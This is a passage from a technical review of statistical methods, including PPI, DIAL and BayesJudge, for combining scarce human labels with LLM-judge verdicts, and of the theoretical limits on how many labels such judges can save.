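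The comparison omits the simplest method, which is to use the known human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, an ordinary 90% interval is about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the interval from the best method compared. In large samples, tuned PPI is at least as precise as human labels alone, but with so few labels its weight is uncertain. The judges were also weak, with error rates that imply $\rho^2$ was between about 0.02 and 0.21, so no method could gain much from their verdicts.

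### Using labels to rank several models

A leaderboard ranks many models, but there may be very few human labels for any one pair. Chatzi and colleagues extend PPI to this case. They combine a small set of human comparisons with a large set from a judge and give each model a range of possible ranks, such as second to fourth. With enough labels, the ranges together contain the true human ranking with a probability the researcher chooses. On Chatbot Arena data, ranges based only on verdicts from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 were less likely to contain it. The method requires no assumption about how well the judge matches people, because a poor judge makes the ranges wider rather than wrong.

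*DIAL* makes stronger assumptions and can save more human labels. It estimates each judge's order effect and its scores for the models, then combines the scores into a consensus. The simplest version assumes that the human scores equal the consensus multiplied by a constant. The human labels are then needed to estimate only that constant, instead of the 19 numbers needed to rank 20 models from human votes alone.

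In theory, if the assumption is exactly right, the method reduces the expected error in predicting human votes from $19/(2n)$ to $1/(2n)$ with $n$ human comparisons, so it needs only a nineteenth of the labels to reach the same expected error. If people and the consensus differ, the method has an extra error $\Delta$ that more labels can't remove. Relying on the consensus is then better only while $n\Delta$ is below 9, which for $\Delta = 0.01$ means up to about 900 human comparisons.

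Multiplying every score by the same positive constant can't change their order, so in this version the ranking comes entirely from the judges, and the human labels show only how large the gaps between models are. In an adaptive version, the human votes can also change the consensus. The weight given to the judges is the one estimated to best predict a human vote left out of the fit.

The researchers tested both versions with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, covering 20 models on Chatbot Arena, 6 on MT-Bench and 5 on PandaLM, another collection of human comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, both versions came close to the held-out human ranking with few human labels. With human votes alone, a Bradley–Terry fit needed at least 800 comparisons to give finite scores in every trial. When the researchers cut the judge data to 2,000 verdicts, the adaptive version kept improving with more human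 votes but the fixed version hardly improved, as one would expect if human votes can't reorder the models in the fixed version.

Much of the benefit at small budgets therefore comes from 21 judges whose consensus already resembled the human ranking. If the judges shared a bias on a task, the fixed version would reproduce that bias. The model also has no separate outcome for ties.

Choosing the comparisons well can matter as much as correcting the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, in a test with a Llama judge and a fixed budget, bias correction alone raised recall of the top-ranked items from 0.50 to 0.61. Adding a rule that favoured comparisons near the boundary of the top group raised recall to 0.82.

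### Modelling disagreement among people

PPI and *DIAL* treat human labels as coming from one population, whereas BayesJudge, the method of Zhang and colleagues, models each rater's errors separately. For each pair of responses, it estimates the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss. It also estimates a position bias for each judge model and, for each human rater, a three-by-three table of how often they report each verdict given the correct one. It updates all these estimates together as new labels arrive.

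Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often two responses are really tied. If raters who must choose split 60 to 40, the true rates could be 60% wins and 40% losses, or 30% wins, 50% ties and 20% losses. To separate these rates, raters need a tie option and the judge has to read each pair in both orders.

On SummEval's news summaries, Zhang and colleagues hid one rater's labels at a time and predicted them from the other raters and GPT-4o-mini.

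| Evidence | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people and the judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| The judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

Adding the judge raised accuracy for the three experts by about 22 points and lowered it for the five crowdworkers by about 27. The judge's verdicts were closer to the experts', and the crowdworkers had outvoted the experts when only human labels counted. A researcher therefore has to decide whose preferences the win rate should represent before combining labels, because no statistical method can settle that.

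BayesJudge also computes an entropy for each pair, which Zhang and colleagues suggest using to send doubtful pairs to people. Entropy had a correlation of 0.40 with disagreement among the eight raters. Disagreement differed mostly between the fifth of pairs with the lowest entropy and the rest, so entropy may be better at finding easy pairs than at ranking hard ones. The estimates also appear to use the same human labels they are compared with, whereas a routing score has to work before anyone has labelled the pair. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested entropy for routing and report no saving in labels.

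### Why the savings are limited

The best-known limit comes from Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, whose subtitle warns that a judge model "won't beat twice the data". They considered every unbiased estimator that uses human and judge verdicts but no other information about the prompts. None can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

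$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many judge verdicts it uses, and tuned PPI is the best of them.

They proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 95 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all five wrong answers and five right ones, so half its rejections are false alarms. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.47, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 190 human labels alone. If the judge instead accepted all 100 answers, its agreement would still be 95%, but its verdicts would add no information.

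Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below two for all six models on MT-Bench when GPT-4 was the judge.

The proof doesn't directly cover most comparisons between SFT, PPO and DPO models. In these comparisons, the score is a win rate, often between 50% and 60%, and the judge's rate of agreement with people is usually higher than the win rate. For an evenly matched pair and a judge with no overall lean, $\rho^2 = (2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the agreement rate.

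| Agreement | Largest saving in labels | 100 labels worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 110 |
| 75% | 25% | 133 |
| 85% | 49% | 196 |
| 95% | 81% | 526 |

A judge can therefore more than double the value of the labels in a close comparison, but only if it agrees with people on more than 85% of the pairs. Few judges do so on close pairs. The same calculation for Rafailov and colleagues' summaries, using the human and GPT-4 win rates with the concise prompt, gives these rough figures:

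| Model compared with PPO | Agreement | Largest saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67% | 11% |
| SFT | 79% | 33% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 85% | 17% |

GPT-4 agreed with people most often on high-temperature PPO, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, so using its verdicts would save only about half as many human labels there as on SFT.

Disagreement between people limits how many labels a better judge could save. No judge's squared correlation with one person's verdicts can exceed the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same pairs. On the DPO summaries, two people agreed 65% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so even a perfect judge could have saved only about 28% of the labels, compared with GPT-4's 11%.

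Later methods avoid the "twice the data" limit by changing its conditions. *DIAL* can save far more human labels when its assumption holds, because it isn't restricted to unbiased estimates and shares information across models. Evaluating may also be easier for a judge than doing the task itself. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum data multiplier rises from two to four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also helped in their tests, but the multiplier stayed below two for models about as strong as the judge.

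Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, use information about the prompts, which the limit excludes. They attribute tuned PPI's often small gains in practice to its use of a single weight for all of a judge's verdicts. A judge may be reliable on some prompts and misleading on others, so that its useful and misleading verdicts cancel out. In one of their constructed examples, the overall correlation between predictions and labels is zero, and tuned PPI gains nothing. Ignoring the predictions in half the range reduces the variance by up to 16%, and the estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the labelled and unlabelled data.

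Dorner and colleagues had already tried a related approach, dividing the items into groups and correcting each group separately. Even then, adding a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the human labels for the strongest models.
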